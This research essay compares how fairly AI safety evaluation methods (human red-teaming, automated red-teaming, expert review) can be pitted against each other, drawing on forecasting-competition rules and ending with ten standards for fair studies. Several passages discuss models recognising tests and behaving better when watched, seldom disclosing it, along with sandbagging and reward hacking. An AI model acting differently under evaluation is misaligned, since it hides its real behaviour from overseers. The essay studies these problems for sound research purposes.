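The results for examples and definitions are weaker evidence than the number of attacks suggests. Whether an attack had either property depended on the original instructions it was derived from, so the 0.217 average covers attacks derived from two of the five originals, and the 0.144 average covers those from the other three. Anthropic's original has examples but no definitions, and Meta's has definitions but no examples. If each original produced about the same number of usable results, the published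 averages imply that Anthropic's did about 13 percentage points better than Meta's. That gap contributes to both findings, and it could be due to the examples, the definitions or something else about the two texts.

The original instructions were meant for people, but only software followed them. A clinician might skim a long briefing or copy the examples too closely. Feffer and colleagues found the same main patterns when they used a more advanced model as the attacker, and again when they used it as the target. They present the simulations as a reason to run studies with people, not as a substitute for them.

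Even so, 0.217 is about 50% higher than 0.144. If only one arm's briefing had examples, two equally good methods could appear to differ by that much.

Both arms can share the same list of risks, definition of a failure and examples, but giving them identical text would not solve the problem. Feffer and colleagues found that instructions for people often list actions that are off limits, while instructions for software commonly tell it to disregard ethical constraints, perhaps because it might otherwise refuse the task. Software also tends to need an exact output format that would only hinder a clinician. Supporters of each method can therefore put the shared content into whatever form works best for their arm. If the researchers write several versions for each arm, they can also check whether results differ more between methods than between versions of the instructions.

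### Access to the target

Ahmad and colleagues describe what OpenAI gains and loses by testing a model at different stages of its development. Testing an early version without safeguards may show what the model is capable of, but some of the failures found will never reach users. Testing the released product shows how it behaves for users, but only after they have started using it. An arm that tests the early version will probably report more failures than one that tests the released product, whichever method it uses.

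The human and automated arms of a study may test different versions of the same product, because developers often update systems that are in use. This can happen if human testers work for three weeks and the testing software runs only on the first night. Researchers can prevent this by freezing one version for the whole study, or by spreading the software's runs over the same three weeks.

The interface testers use also affects which failures they find. Ahmad and colleagues describe testers working through an API, which allows scripted tests, through the ordinary product, or through special platforms that can show several answers side by side. A tester who sees four answers at once can spot an occasional failure that would take four attempts to find in an ordinary chat window.

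Some evaluators also get the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or the developer's internal records. In the sandbagging study, once the blue team could train the models as well as question them, it found a model it had missed earlier. Suppose red-teamers and expert reviewers each examine a chatbot with 20 flaws through chat alone. New teams of both kinds then examine it using chat and the company's internal test records.

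| Arm | Flaws found through chat alone | Flaws found with internal records too |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teamers | 9 | 14 |
| Expert reviewers | 6 | 15 |

A study that gave red-teamers only chat access and gave reviewers the records would find that expert review wins, 15 flaws to 9. With equal access, the reviewers win by one flaw when both groups have the records and lose by three when both have only chat. An outside evaluator who will only have chat access should therefore choose red-teaming, while the company itself has little reason to prefer either method. Researchers cannot always test both methods with both kinds of access, because expert review sometimes consists of reading records. They can still give the records to the red-teamers, which would show how much of the reviewers' success comes from the records.

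### What each arm knows and learns

Prior knowledge of the target works much like extra access. According to Ahmad and colleagues, a briefing may describe the model's known capabilities, limitations and existing safeguards. Testers who worked on the previous version already know some of this, and attacker software may have been trained on a related model. Researchers can give every arm the same briefing and practice period, but they cannot remove what testers already know. Using a target that is new to everyone reduces the problem, as does reporting each arm's earlier contact with similar models.

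Human testers and software also learn during the test, at very different rates. Feffer and colleagues call how feedback is handled one of the sharpest differences between the instructions for people and for software. Human testers usually have their findings assessed afterwards, while software often gets a score after each attempt and uses it to plan the next. GPT-Red, for example, had richer feedback than the people whose results OpenAI compared it with. A study could show human testers the same scores, though some would probably find a short explanation more helpful.

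Feedback causes a further problem if it comes from the judge that decides the final result. Software that sees thousands of scores can drift towards responses that the judge wrongly labels as failures, and its success rate will then rise without it finding more real failures. A human tester with 50 scores has much less opportunity to do this. Using one judge for feedback and a different one for the final count reduces the software's advantage, provided the two judges don't make the same mistakes.

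### A target that recognises the test

Even if both arms have the same version, briefing and access, the target may behave differently in each because of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A model that recognises one method's tests may behave better under that method only, so the method will find fewer failures than it otherwise would.

OpenAI reported in December 2026 that its newer models can often tell when they are in a test, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

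Evaluators cannot rely on models to mention that they have recognized an evaluation. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* gives figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In the AI Security Institute's tests, the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but it disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

Some tests are easier to recognise than others. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to identify the evaluations. Given a random transcript of each kind, the models would rate the evaluation as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each company's newest model did better than its older ones. Li and colleagues regard these results as an upper limit on what models notice without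 being asked. The results do not show whether models change their behaviour when they recognise a test.

If a chatbot behaves differently when it recognises a test, the effect on a comparison could be large. Suppose it gives dangerous advice in 10% of conversations that it takes to be real and 2% of those it recognises as tests. It recognises 90% of the items in an automated evaluation as tests, but only 30% of clinicians' conversations. The automated evaluation will then measure a failure rate of 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%, and the clinicians will measure 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 10% = 7.6%. The clinicians will appear to be nearly three times as good at drawing out failures, even if both methods covered the same symptoms.

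Unconvincing tests can also produce failures that users would never meet. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly because it has detected that its actions in a simulation have no real consequences. Expert review avoids both problems if the experts read records of real conversations, because the model was not being tested during them. It loses this advantage if the answers are generated for the review.

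Whether the clinicians' 7.6% reflects an unfair advantage depends on why the model recognised fewer of their conversations as tests. If clinicians naturally write like patients, that realism is a strength of their method and should count in its favour. If the model recognised the automated evaluation because of a careless detail, such as a simulated appointment system that returned impossible dates, the researchers could fix it, and the comparison was unfair to the automated method.

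*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes between awareness that comes from the task and awareness that comes from the test environment. If a request itself makes the model suspicious, the same request from a real user would probably do so too, so the test still represents real use. Suspicion caused by the test environment disappears once the model is in use, so the test result may be misleading.

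None of these studies measured how often the same model recognises human red-teaming, automated red-teaming and automated evaluations as tests, or how much its behaviour changes under each. The size of the bias in a comparison of the three methods is therefore unknown. Researchers could estimate it by giving a chatbot the same 100 health questions as test items, as messages from attacker software and as messages typed by clinicians, then comparing the failure rates. They could also mix the transcripts from each method with transcripts of real use and ask the chatbot to pick out the tests.

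The real transcripts in the second check should come from the target or a closely related model. Otherwise, the check may detect differences in writing style instead of signs of a test. When Li and colleagues had six models classify real transcripts produced by all six, which model had produced a transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in the scores. All six models scored transcripts from Claude models as more like real use.

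## What forecasting competitions do to keep comparisons fair

Researchers who run every method in a comparison themselves may be criticised for handling one badly. Two forecasting researchers faced this criticism in 1979 and responded by letting other people run the methods. Forecasting contest organisers have since had more than 40 years to learn which rules keep a comparison fair.

### An argument about skill

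Time series forecasting predicts the next values of a sequence, such as a shop's monthly sales, from the earlier ones. *Accuracy of Forecasting* (Makridakis and Hibon, 1979) compared methods on 111 series, and simple methods did well against sophisticated ones. This annoyed statisticians who favoured the Box–Jenkins approach, in which an analyst studies each series and chooses a model from a large family.

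Hyndman's *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions* describes the discussion at the Royal Statistical Society, where Chris Chatfield found it hard to believe that Box–Jenkins, properly applied, could do worse than so many simple methods. He thought differences between studies were "more likely to depend on the skill of the analyst", and that the study's two analysts were more comfortable with simple procedures. Nobody could tell from the study whether he was right, because the same two people had applied every method.

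Makridakis and Hibon followed up with the M-competition, whose results appeared in 1982. It used 1,001 series, and experts ran their own methods. Hyndman calls it the first true forecasting competition because anyone could submit forecasts. But according to *The future of forecasting competitions* (Makridakis, Fry and colleagues, 2021), it had only seven participants, all of whom the organiser knew and invited by telephone or post.

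The results largely confirmed those of 1979, and this time the organisers' lack of skill could not explain them. But the entrants also wrote the paper. Armstrong and Lusk (1983), in *Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)*, report that the authors struggled to agree on an interpretation because many had "a vested interest in certain methods". Partly for this reason, the paper consisted mostly of tables. Armstrong and Lusk then invited 14 outside experts to interpret the results, and published the seven commentaries they received alongside separate replies from seven of the nine authors.

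### The freedom that each rule removes

When entrants run their own methods, the organiser cannot use a rival method badly. Other rules restrict the entrants, or both the entrants and the organiser.

Most organisers give entrants the earlier part of each series and withhold the rest. This stops entrants from tuning a method on the data that will decide its score, as the invented team with 20 versions of its attacker software did. Withholding data works only if entrants can't find it elsewhere. Makridakis and colleagues advise against publishing the dates of the series in a contest like M4, held in 2018, because entrants who know them may be able to work out what happened next.

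A live contest closes this gap because entrants submit their forecasts before the outcome occurs. They can't look up the answers or revise a forecast afterwards, and the organiser can't choose questions by checking which answers suit a favoured method. Armstrong notes that the second M-competition ran in real time. Live contests are slow, and those that ask for new forecasts in every round lose more of their participants.

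Organisers also include simple benchmark methods, so entrants can't choose a weak method to compare theirs against. The usual benchmark is the naive forecast, which assumes that the next value will equal the last one. Robert McLaughlin, a commentator on the M-competition, used it to check 15 methods on 68 monthly series. The naive forecast was wrong by 20% on average, and the best method reduced that error by 38%. When McLaughlin adjusted the naive forecast for the seasons, only six of the 15 methods still beat it. Most of the 15 had beaten the unadjusted forecast mainly by predicting seasonal patterns, such as sales rising every December.

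If the organiser fixes the accuracy measure beforehand, nobody can later choose the measure on which their preferred method happened to win. A contest with a public leaderboard, such as those on the website Kaggle, has to fix the measure before the first entry arrives. The organisers of M4 and M5 also published hypotheses about the results in advance, a practice that Makridakis and colleagues compare to preregistration in psychology.

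When a contest publishes every result, entrants can't hide their failures. In the story of ten teams with the same useless idea, eight published nothing, but in a contest their scores would have appeared in the table beside those of the two lucky teams. Publishing the code as well lets others check how an entrant got its score. M4 required this, and its organisers reproduced the vast majority of the methods. In M5 they reproduced only those of the winners and a few others in the top 50.

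None of these rules controls how the organiser describes the outcome. After the third competition, which used 3,003 series, Makridakis and Hibon wrote that the results supported their earlier findings. Hyndman points out that neither of the two best methods was obviously simple. One was a commercial program with an unpublished algorithm, and the other looked complicated, although he and a colleague later showed that it amounted to averaging two simple methods.

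The best evidence that the rules work is that later competitions contradicted Makridakis's own conclusion about simple methods. Sophisticated methods beat simple ones in M4, which had 100,000 series, and in M5, and Makridakis and colleagues say so plainly.

### What the rules leave open

Even in a well-run contest, the ranking depends on the measure. Everette Gardner, another commentator on the M-competition, observed that a Bayesian method had the lowest mean squared error but was mediocre on other measures. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, which suits a factory that can't quickly expand its capacity. A combination of six methods beat its components on average percentage error, but not on median percentage error or squared error. Fixing the measure in advance prevents people from exploiting such differences, but someone still has to choose the measure based on which errors matter.

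Paul Newbold, who had co-written a smaller comparison in 1974, thought that significance tests on the results meant little because nobody can draw a random sample of all time series. Narrower contests have the same problem. M5 used sales from ten American stores, and Makridakis and colleagues warn that its findings may not apply to a grocer in China, or even to another American grocer a few years later. Findings from a contest between AI evaluation methods on three chatbots might likewise not apply to other chatbots.

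Newbold also complained that 22 of the 24 approaches in the M-competition ran without any human judgement, whereas real forecasters look at their data and think about it. A large contest can force entrants to automate because, as Makridakis and colleagues note, software may be the only feasible way to produce many thousands of forecasts. If the organiser of a safety contest asked for verdicts on 50,000 conversations within a few days, expert reviewers would effectively be excluded, even though the rules would be the same for everyone.

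Entrants also choose whether to take part. M5 attracted 8,229 participants in its two tracks, with $100,000 in prizes, but M3 had only one entry that used neural networks. That entry did relatively poorly, but a single entry is weak evidence about a whole family of methods. Unequal numbers also give the more popular method an advantage when the best entries are compared. Suppose 5,000 people enter a safety contest with attacker software and ten enter with expert review. If both methods are equally good and the entrants' scores follow the same bell curve, the best software entry will typically be about 3.7 standard deviations above average and the best expert entry about 1.5. Comparing typical entries would remove this advantage, but not any difference between the kinds of people who chose each method.

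### A tournament with experiments inside it

In 2011, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, began a forecasting tournament that dealt with some of these problems. The tournament was part of the Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) programme. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes how five research programmes competed to produce the most accurate probabilities. Each could recruit, train and organise its forecasters as it liked, but the intelligence community chose the questions, which covered matters such as oil prices, clashes between China and Japan, and changes of leadership in Russia and Zimbabwe.

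IARPA scored everyone by the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event a probability p, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score for that forecast is

(p − o)².

The final score is the average over all forecasts, and lower is better. The tournament also added the squared error for the event not happening, which, as Aldous notes, doubles its scores. A forecaster who said 90% scored 0.02 if the event happened and 1.62 if it didn't. A forecaster who always said 50% would score 0.50.

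The Good Judgment Project, led by researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, won. According to Tetlock and colleagues, its best method for combining forecasts was 60% more accurate than the average of its own control group and 40% more accurate than the other programmes. We can't tell from these figures why it won, because the project differed from its rivals in many ways.

To find the causes, the project ran experiments within its own team, which Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, describe. In the first year, 1,593 people gave probabilities and another 653 traded in a prediction market. The researchers randomly assigned the 1,593 to nine conditions. Participants received no training, training in imagining scenarios, or training in probability, which took about 45 minutes. They worked alone, alone but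 with a view of other people's forecasts, or in teams of up to 25. These are the average scores for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of a question:

| | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| In a team | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

Who worked in a team was decided at random, so differences in talent between the groups are unlikely to explain this pattern. Tetlock and colleagues estimate that training, teamwork, and recruiting and keeping better forecasters each improved accuracy by about 10%. Better statistical methods for combining the forecasts added 35%. The recruitment figure is less certain than the figures for training and teamwork because it comes from comparing the project's forecasters with those of other programmes.

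In the second year, the project put the top 2% of forecasters into elite teams. These "superforecasters" scored 0.19 in the middle two weeks, compared with 0.28 for ordinary teams with probability training. The project selected them on one year's questions and scored them on the next year's, so luck can't account for much of the gap. But they were already skilled forecasters, so the comparison doesn't show how much being on an elite team helped.

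Forecasters in the experiments chose which questions to answer and when to update. Mellers and colleagues adjusted for the difficulty of the questions and found that training and teamwork still mattered after they accounted for timing and updating. *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* reanalysed the data with a model of forecasters' underlying ability. After controlling for such influences, it found that the benefits of teams and training shrank, largely disappeared or in some cases reversed. The two analyses measure different things, since a team might produce better forecasts without making its members more able. IARPA (2017) released millions of the project's forecasts, so outsiders can examine the disagreement.

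IARPA later stopped letting the programmes recruit their own forecasters. In its next tournament, which began in 2017, it randomly assigned forecasters to three research groups at the start of each season, as *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* explains. An organiser of a safety contest could do the same by recruiting 60 clinicians and randomly assigning each to the red-teaming arm or the expert-review arm.

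### Markets against polls

The Good Judgment Project also compared two ways of collecting forecasts. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents on a one-dollar contract suggests a probability of about 60%. In a prediction poll, people state their probabilities directly. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* reports an experiment that randomly assigned more than 2,400 participants to markets or polls and covered 261 events over two seasons.

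Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the polls. The researchers then recombined the poll answers, giving more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and correcting the probabilities for typical errors. After these changes, polls of people working in teams were more accurate than the markets. Tetlock told Penn Today that, in theory, markets should always win (*Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*).

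Either result could honestly have been reported as the main finding. A market combines opinions automatically, but a poll needs a formula to combine them, so the contest partly measured the skill of the people who designed that formula. The same problem affects a popular claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* explains that the gap came partly from different ways of combining forecasts. When both groups used prediction markets, they did about equally well.

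### Scoring a safety evaluation by what happens next

Safety evaluation methods could compete in a similar way. Before a company releases a health chatbot, for example, the evaluators using each method would turn their results into probabilities for a list of possible events after release, and the organiser would score those probabilities once the outcomes were known. This would put transcripts, failure rates and panel opinions on one scale, and it would test how well each method predicts harm in use.

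The events have to be precise enough that nobody can argue about them later. "The chatbot will give dangerous advice" is too vague. "Within 90 days, two independent physicians will confirm from a user's records that the chatbot missed a heart attack" is much better. In this invented example, each event is a confirmed case within 90 days:

| Event | Outcome | Red-teaming | Automated evaluation | Expert review |
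|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed heart attack | Happened | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Lethal dose recommended | Did not happen | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Dangerous drug combination approved | Did not happen | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Sick child sent to hospital too late | Happened | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| **Brier score** | | **0.275** | **0.175** | **0.113** |

For red-teaming, the squared errors are 0.01, 0.64, 0.36 and 0.09, which average 0.275, worse than the 0.25 an arm would get by forecasting 50% every time. The red-teamers gave all four failures high probabilities because they had transcripts of each one, but ordinary users don't try as hard to make a chatbot fail.

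Four events are far too few for a ranking. If the chatbot had recommended a lethal dose, red-teaming would have scored 0.125 and come first, ahead of expert review at 0.213 and automated evaluation at 0.325.

The Brier score has the advantage that an arm can't expect to gain by misreporting its beliefs. Suppose an arm believes that an event has a probability p but reports q. Its expected score is

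p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on the report, so the expected score is lowest when q equals p. This protection weakens if only the winner gets a prize. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of someone in 2023 forecasting American politics for 2025. If the presidential election is 50/50, a forecaster who picks one winner and bases every other forecast on that guess has a good chance of topping the table and a good chance of failing completely. Rewarding arms for their scores instead of their rank would remove much of the incentive to gamble like this.

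### Events that rarely happen

The most serious failures are often rare, and the Brier score is poor at distinguishing forecasts of rare events. If each event has a 1% chance of happening, an arm that always forecasts 0% has an expected score of 0.0100, while an arm that always forecasts the correct 1% has an expected score of 0.0099. It would take about 1,600 independent events for the expected gap to reach twice its standard error.

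The Brier score barely rewards a method for estimating the overall level of risk correctly, but it can reward one for identifying which rare events will happen. Suppose ten of 1,000 listed events happen. One method gives 20 of the events a 50% chance, including all ten that happen, and gives the rest a 0% chance. Its score is 0.005, where lower is better. That is about half the score of a method that gives every event a 1% chance.

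A logarithmic score, the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, is stricter than the Brier score. A forecaster who gives a probability of 0 to an event that then occurs gets an infinite penalty. For events with a 1% frequency, forecasting 0.1% instead of 1% makes the expected logarithmic score about 25% worse but the expected Brier score less than 1% worse. The logarithmic score still can't provide information about events that never happen during the study.

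Researchers can also score the methods on minor failures that occur more often, such as recommending a painkiller without asking about allergies. They could have hundreds of outcomes in a few weeks. But they would have to assume that a method which predicts minor failures well also predicts catastrophic ones. That assumption may be wrong, for example if catastrophes mostly involve users who deliberately attack the system.

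### Failures that somebody repairs

Repairs distort this kind of scoring just as they distort a reference standard based on later incidents. Suppose the physicians forecast an 80% chance that the chatbot will miss a heart attack, and the company repairs the flaw before release. The chatbot then misses no heart attacks, and the physicians' forecast scores 0.64, which is worse than the 0.0025 scored by an arm that overlooked the flaw and forecast 5%.

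Conditional forecasts avoid some of this. The physicians could give a probability of 80% if the company leaves the chatbot unchanged and 5% if the company retrains it, and the organiser would score only the forecast whose condition came true. The ACE tournament included some conditional questions. But companies repair the worst flaws first, so the organiser would seldom get to score the warnings about them.

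Researchers could keep those warnings in the study by testing a frozen copy of the target. The company would release the repaired chatbot, while researchers tested the unrepaired copy on volunteers playing patients, or on records of past conversations. Nobody would be in danger, and every arm would forecast the behaviour of the same unchanged system. However, the outcomes would come from a trial instead of real use, so their quality would depend on how well the trial imitated real patients. The trial's designers would also need to be independent of the arms, since a trial with many volunteers trying to trick the chatbot would favour the red-teamers.

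### Turning a transcript into a probability

An automated evaluation with questions sampled from real use produces a failure rate, which converts fairly directly into a forecast. A red-team transcript doesn't provide a rate, so someone has to judge how often users will run into the failure. If red teaming scores badly, the testers may have found the wrong failures, or the person who estimated the probabilities may have been a poor forecaster. The experiment with markets and polls suggests that how findings are converted into probabilities could determine which method scores better.

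One solution is to forecast with a formula fitted to earlier releases, such as "multiply the failure rate in red-teaming by 0.02". The formula treats every release alike, and its forecasts don't depend on a forecaster's talent. But fitting it requires a history of releases with known outcomes, and it ignores everything in a transcript that isn't a number.

Another option is to assign forecasters to groups at random, as the Good Judgment Project did. An organiser could give 200 forecasters a basic description of the chatbot and split them into four groups of 50. One group would get nothing more, and each of the others would also get the results of a different evaluation method. If the group with no results scored 0.20 on average and the group with the expert review scored 0.15, the review would have improved the forecasts by 0.05. Since the groups would be about equally skilled, the differences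 between their scores would reflect how much the results helped the forecasters. A clearly written report would have an advantage over a confusing one, which seems fair because the people who decide on a release also have to read it.

### Using past events instead of waiting

Waiting for incidents takes months, so researchers may prefer a backtest, in which forecasters predict past events using only information available beforehand. Software can do the forecasting cheaply and would also handle the conversion step. But Paleka and colleagues show that later information easily leaks into such tests.

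The choice of questions can also leak some of the answers. Suppose a forecaster in 2025 is given a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster who knows that the question has already been resolved can rule out "yes". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set revealed their answers this way, because the event had resolved early. In another set, at least 10% were trivial for a similar reason. Questions that researchers generate from news reports are worse, since newspapers mostly cover things that happened. On one such set, even weak classifiers got more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions right. A list of past AI incidents would have the same fault, because the press doesn't report cases where a chatbot correctly recognizes a heart attack.

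Search engines also leak information about later events. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6", restricting results to dates before 2020, and got pages about American politics, although the date became politically famous only in 2021. A model may also know about events after its stated cutoff date. GPT-4o, whose official cutoff was October 2023, denied knowing of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of the meeting, though it could have guessed this from earlier news.

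Telling a model to ignore what it learned later doesn't solve the problem. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains that models can't reliably judge which of their knowledge dates from before the cutoff, so it breaks a model's reasoning into separate claims and checks the date of each one. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which researchers could have confirmed any possible answer by the time of the test. They also treat a model's release date as a safer limit on its knowledge than its stated cutoff.

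Models may also copy human forecasts they find online, so a model that matches human forecasters may have contributed nothing of its own. The organiser of a safety contest could prevent this by keeping each arm's probabilities sealed until every arm has submitted.

### Forecasts for ChatGPT releases

The closest existing test of these ideas is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next response. An automated grader labelled the responses, and the share with each kind of misbehaviour became the forecast for the new model. After the release, the same grader labelled real conversations. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March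 2026.

The design follows several rules of the forecasting contests. Williams and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses and scoring rule, and they fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, but they changed their procedure after the model's release. They compared the simulation with two alternatives. One was OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a fixed set of real requests on which earlier models had misbehaved. The other was a naive forecast that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model.

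The simulation did not beat the naive forecast, which predicted no change, overall (p = 0.66), although it was better in 11 of 20 categories. Many rates had hardly changed since GPT-5.2, so the naive forecast was hard to improve on. The simulation did beat Challenging Prompts on six of the nine kinds of misbehaviour that both covered, and the overall difference was just statistically significant (p = 0.047, one-sided test), so the study would have looked like a clear success for the simulation without the naive benchmark.

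The simulation did better where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For GPT-5.4, it beat the naive forecast in eight of 11 such categories. Across the releases, it predicted the direction of these larger changes correctly 92% of the time in the categories it shared with Challenging Prompts, compared with 54% for Challenging Prompts. A company would value that ability, but the company can't know before a release which rates will change.

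The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for a misbehaviour called calculator hacking. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, particularly in how tools behaved. They estimate that with a perfect simulation of the environment, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

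Forecasting rates over many conversations partly avoids the problem of rare events, because even a misbehaviour that occurs once in 10,000 responses will turn up repeatedly. The problem of repairs remains. Misbehaviour rates often varied more during a single release than between one release and the next, and OpenAI was changing the models' standing instructions during that time. The simulation also produced rates directly, while the researchers had to convert the Challenging Prompts scores into rates with a formula fitted to a few earlier models, so some of the Challenging Prompts errors may come from the formula.

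The study also measured outcomes with the automated grader, not by harm to users. If the grader labels a harmless answer as dangerous, it will probably do so both before and after release, and the forecast will look accurate. Everyone who ran the study works for OpenAI, which developed the simulation. Outsiders could try it with public chat records, which Williams and colleagues found gave weaker but still informative forecasts.

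Both methods in the study are automated evaluations, so it doesn't show how well human red-teamers or expert reviewers would have predicted the same rates. The evidence about other kinds of test is only suggestive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. This is a reason to be wary of relying on benchmarks, but a benchmark score can't be right or wrong about how often such answers will occur unless it comes with a stated forecast.

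Some developers check a condition for accurate forecasts rather than the accuracy of the forecasts themselves. The *Beam Model Technical Report* compares how often a model mentions being tested during safety evaluations with how often it does so in real use. The rates were similar except in the jailbreak evaluation, where the model sometimes remarked that the user was attempting a jailbreak. Similar rates make it more plausible that behaviour in the tests will carry over to real use, but models don't always mention it when they recognise a test.

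## Standards for a fair comparison study

Forecasting contests fix their questions, scoring rule and benchmark before the first entry arrives, and researchers who compare AI evaluation methods can do much the same. The ten standards below follow the order of a study. Most adapt guidance from AI research or medicine. Three appear to be new as requirements for AI evaluation: approval by each method's advocates, selection of test cases and targets by people with no stake in the result, and budgets in several units.

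### Before the study starts

1. State one claim, and the estimand that would support it. "Software beats clinicians" is too vague, but "for $400, software finds a larger share of planted flaws than a clinician does" tells readers what the team will count. This stops the team from choosing a flattering quantity afterwards. It combines the first two recommendations in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. An outsider can check that the headline result uses the stated quantity. The cost is a few hours of argument and the loss of other possible headlines.

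2. Declare allegiances. Every author and judge lists the methods they have built, sold, taught or publicly recommended, and says which one they expect to win. This doesn't remove researcher allegiance, but it tells readers which arm to check hardest. Outsiders can compare the declarations with the authors' publications and employers. It takes an hour. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, already discloses in its reports on companies any conflict of interest that it could not mitigate.

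3. Ask an advocate of each method to approve how the study will use it. The advocate sees the tools, settings, staff and instructions in advance, and the team publishes the advocate's verdict. This prevents a team from testing a feeble version of a rival method, and an outsider can simply ask the advocate. It adapts the rules of adversarial collaboration. The cost is a few weeks' delay and the risk that someone who expects to lose will refuse, so the team should be free to go ahead and print the objections beside the result.

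### Setting up the arms

4. Let people with no stake choose the test cases and targets. They define the range of cases that matters, draw from it at random and pick more than one target. This prevents a team from using cases or targets that happen to suit its own method. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend checking that compliance with each request would really count as a failure, but they do not say who should choose the requests. If the team publishes the full list and the random seed (the number that starts the draw), anyone can repeat the selection. The cost is a fee and some loss of control, and neutral people may choose badly if they know little about the subject.

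5. Assign people to methods at random, or have each person use every method in a counterbalanced order. This keeps differences in skill from looking like differences between methods, and it follows the medical tool QUADAS-C. Outsiders can check the assignment list, provided it includes everyone who dropped out. The study will need more people or more of each person's time.

6. Report each arm's budget in hours, money, attempts and access, and give its findings at several levels of spending. A single unit can hide a large advantage. An outsider with the logs can recalculate the cost per finding. Keeping the records is cheap, though companies may not want to reveal what computing costs them, in which case they can use list prices.

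7. Publish the instructions for every arm. Otherwise one arm may have had a much more helpful briefing. Feffer and colleagues recommend describing instructions at least along their thirteen dimensions, and regard results as uninterpretable without them. They found that some teams publish the full text, some withhold it to prevent misuse and some never describe it. A team that has to withhold it can publish a description and show the text to an outside reader. This fits the "selective disclosure" that Canada's AI safety institute recommends, according to a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute. Disclosure costs almost nothing for written instructions. For events held in person, someone also has to write down what the organisers said when testers asked questions.

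### Judging and publishing

8. Hide the source of each finding from the judges, and measure their error rates for every method. Blinding counters the judges' preferences, and the error rates expose a judge who is harsher on one arm. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack method that had a success rate of zero on every model under one automated judge and up to 0.43 under another. Outsiders can check the error rates by relabelling a published sample. Skilled labelling is often the largest cost after the arms themselves.

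9. Include a simple baseline with as many attempts as the arms have. This shows whether a method adds anything to mere repetition. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend it for new attack methods that count the best of many attempts, with the unmodified request as the baseline. In a study with human testers, the baseline could be a novice with an ordinary chat window. An outsider can compare the budgets. It's cheap for software and moderately cheap for people.

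10. Preregister the analysis and publish the results whatever they are. This prevents a team from changing the analysis to suit the data or hiding a result it dislikes. Outsiders can compare the plan with the paper. Writing the plan takes a few days, and the larger cost is having to publish an unwelcome result.

### What preregistration can and can't prevent

To preregister a study, the team files its plan in a public registry that date-stamps it. The plan states the claim, the estimand, the number of people and runs, the rules for dropping data and the statistical test. The team can change the plan later, but it has to list every change in the paper and label unplanned analyses as such.

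Preregistration exposes teams that stop collecting data as soon as they get a significant result. If two methods are equally good, a team that tests once for a difference at the usual 5% level will wrongly find one 5% of the time. Testing after each fifth of the data and stopping at the first significant result raises that rate to about 14%. Readers of the final paper would see nothing unusual in its statistics.

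AI researchers can evade preregistration more easily than medical researchers can. A drug trial takes years and leaves records in many hospitals, but a team can run attacker software overnight, look at the results and then register a plan that fits them. The registration date shows only that the plan is older than the paper. The people who choose the targets can prevent this by keeping them secret until the team has registered its plan.

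A registered plan doesn't force anyone to publish. Some journals solve this with registered reports, in which reviewers accept or reject the plan before any results exist. A team that publishes elsewhere could have an outsider hold the data and post the main results on an agreed date. A company might reasonably want 90 days to fix dangerous failures first, but an open-ended delay would let it suppress the study.

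### How existing guidance compares

STARD, a 30-item checklist for studies of diagnostic tests, includes items on funding, registration, unclear results and whether the people reading one test knew the result of the other. Because it is a reporting standard, a badly designed study can satisfy it by describing its faults accurately. QUADAS-C deals more directly with design. Neither gives much attention to budgets for repeated runs, because a laboratory normally runs a blood test only once.

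Among AI guidance, the recommendations of Chouldechova and colleagues come closest to these standards. They cover definitions, comparable estimands, suitable test cases and judges' errors, but not who runs the study or how people come to use each method. Chouldechova and colleagues also warn that researchers often can't correct faults afterwards unless they logged their data in great detail. That is a good reason to keep every attempt and response instead of just the totals.

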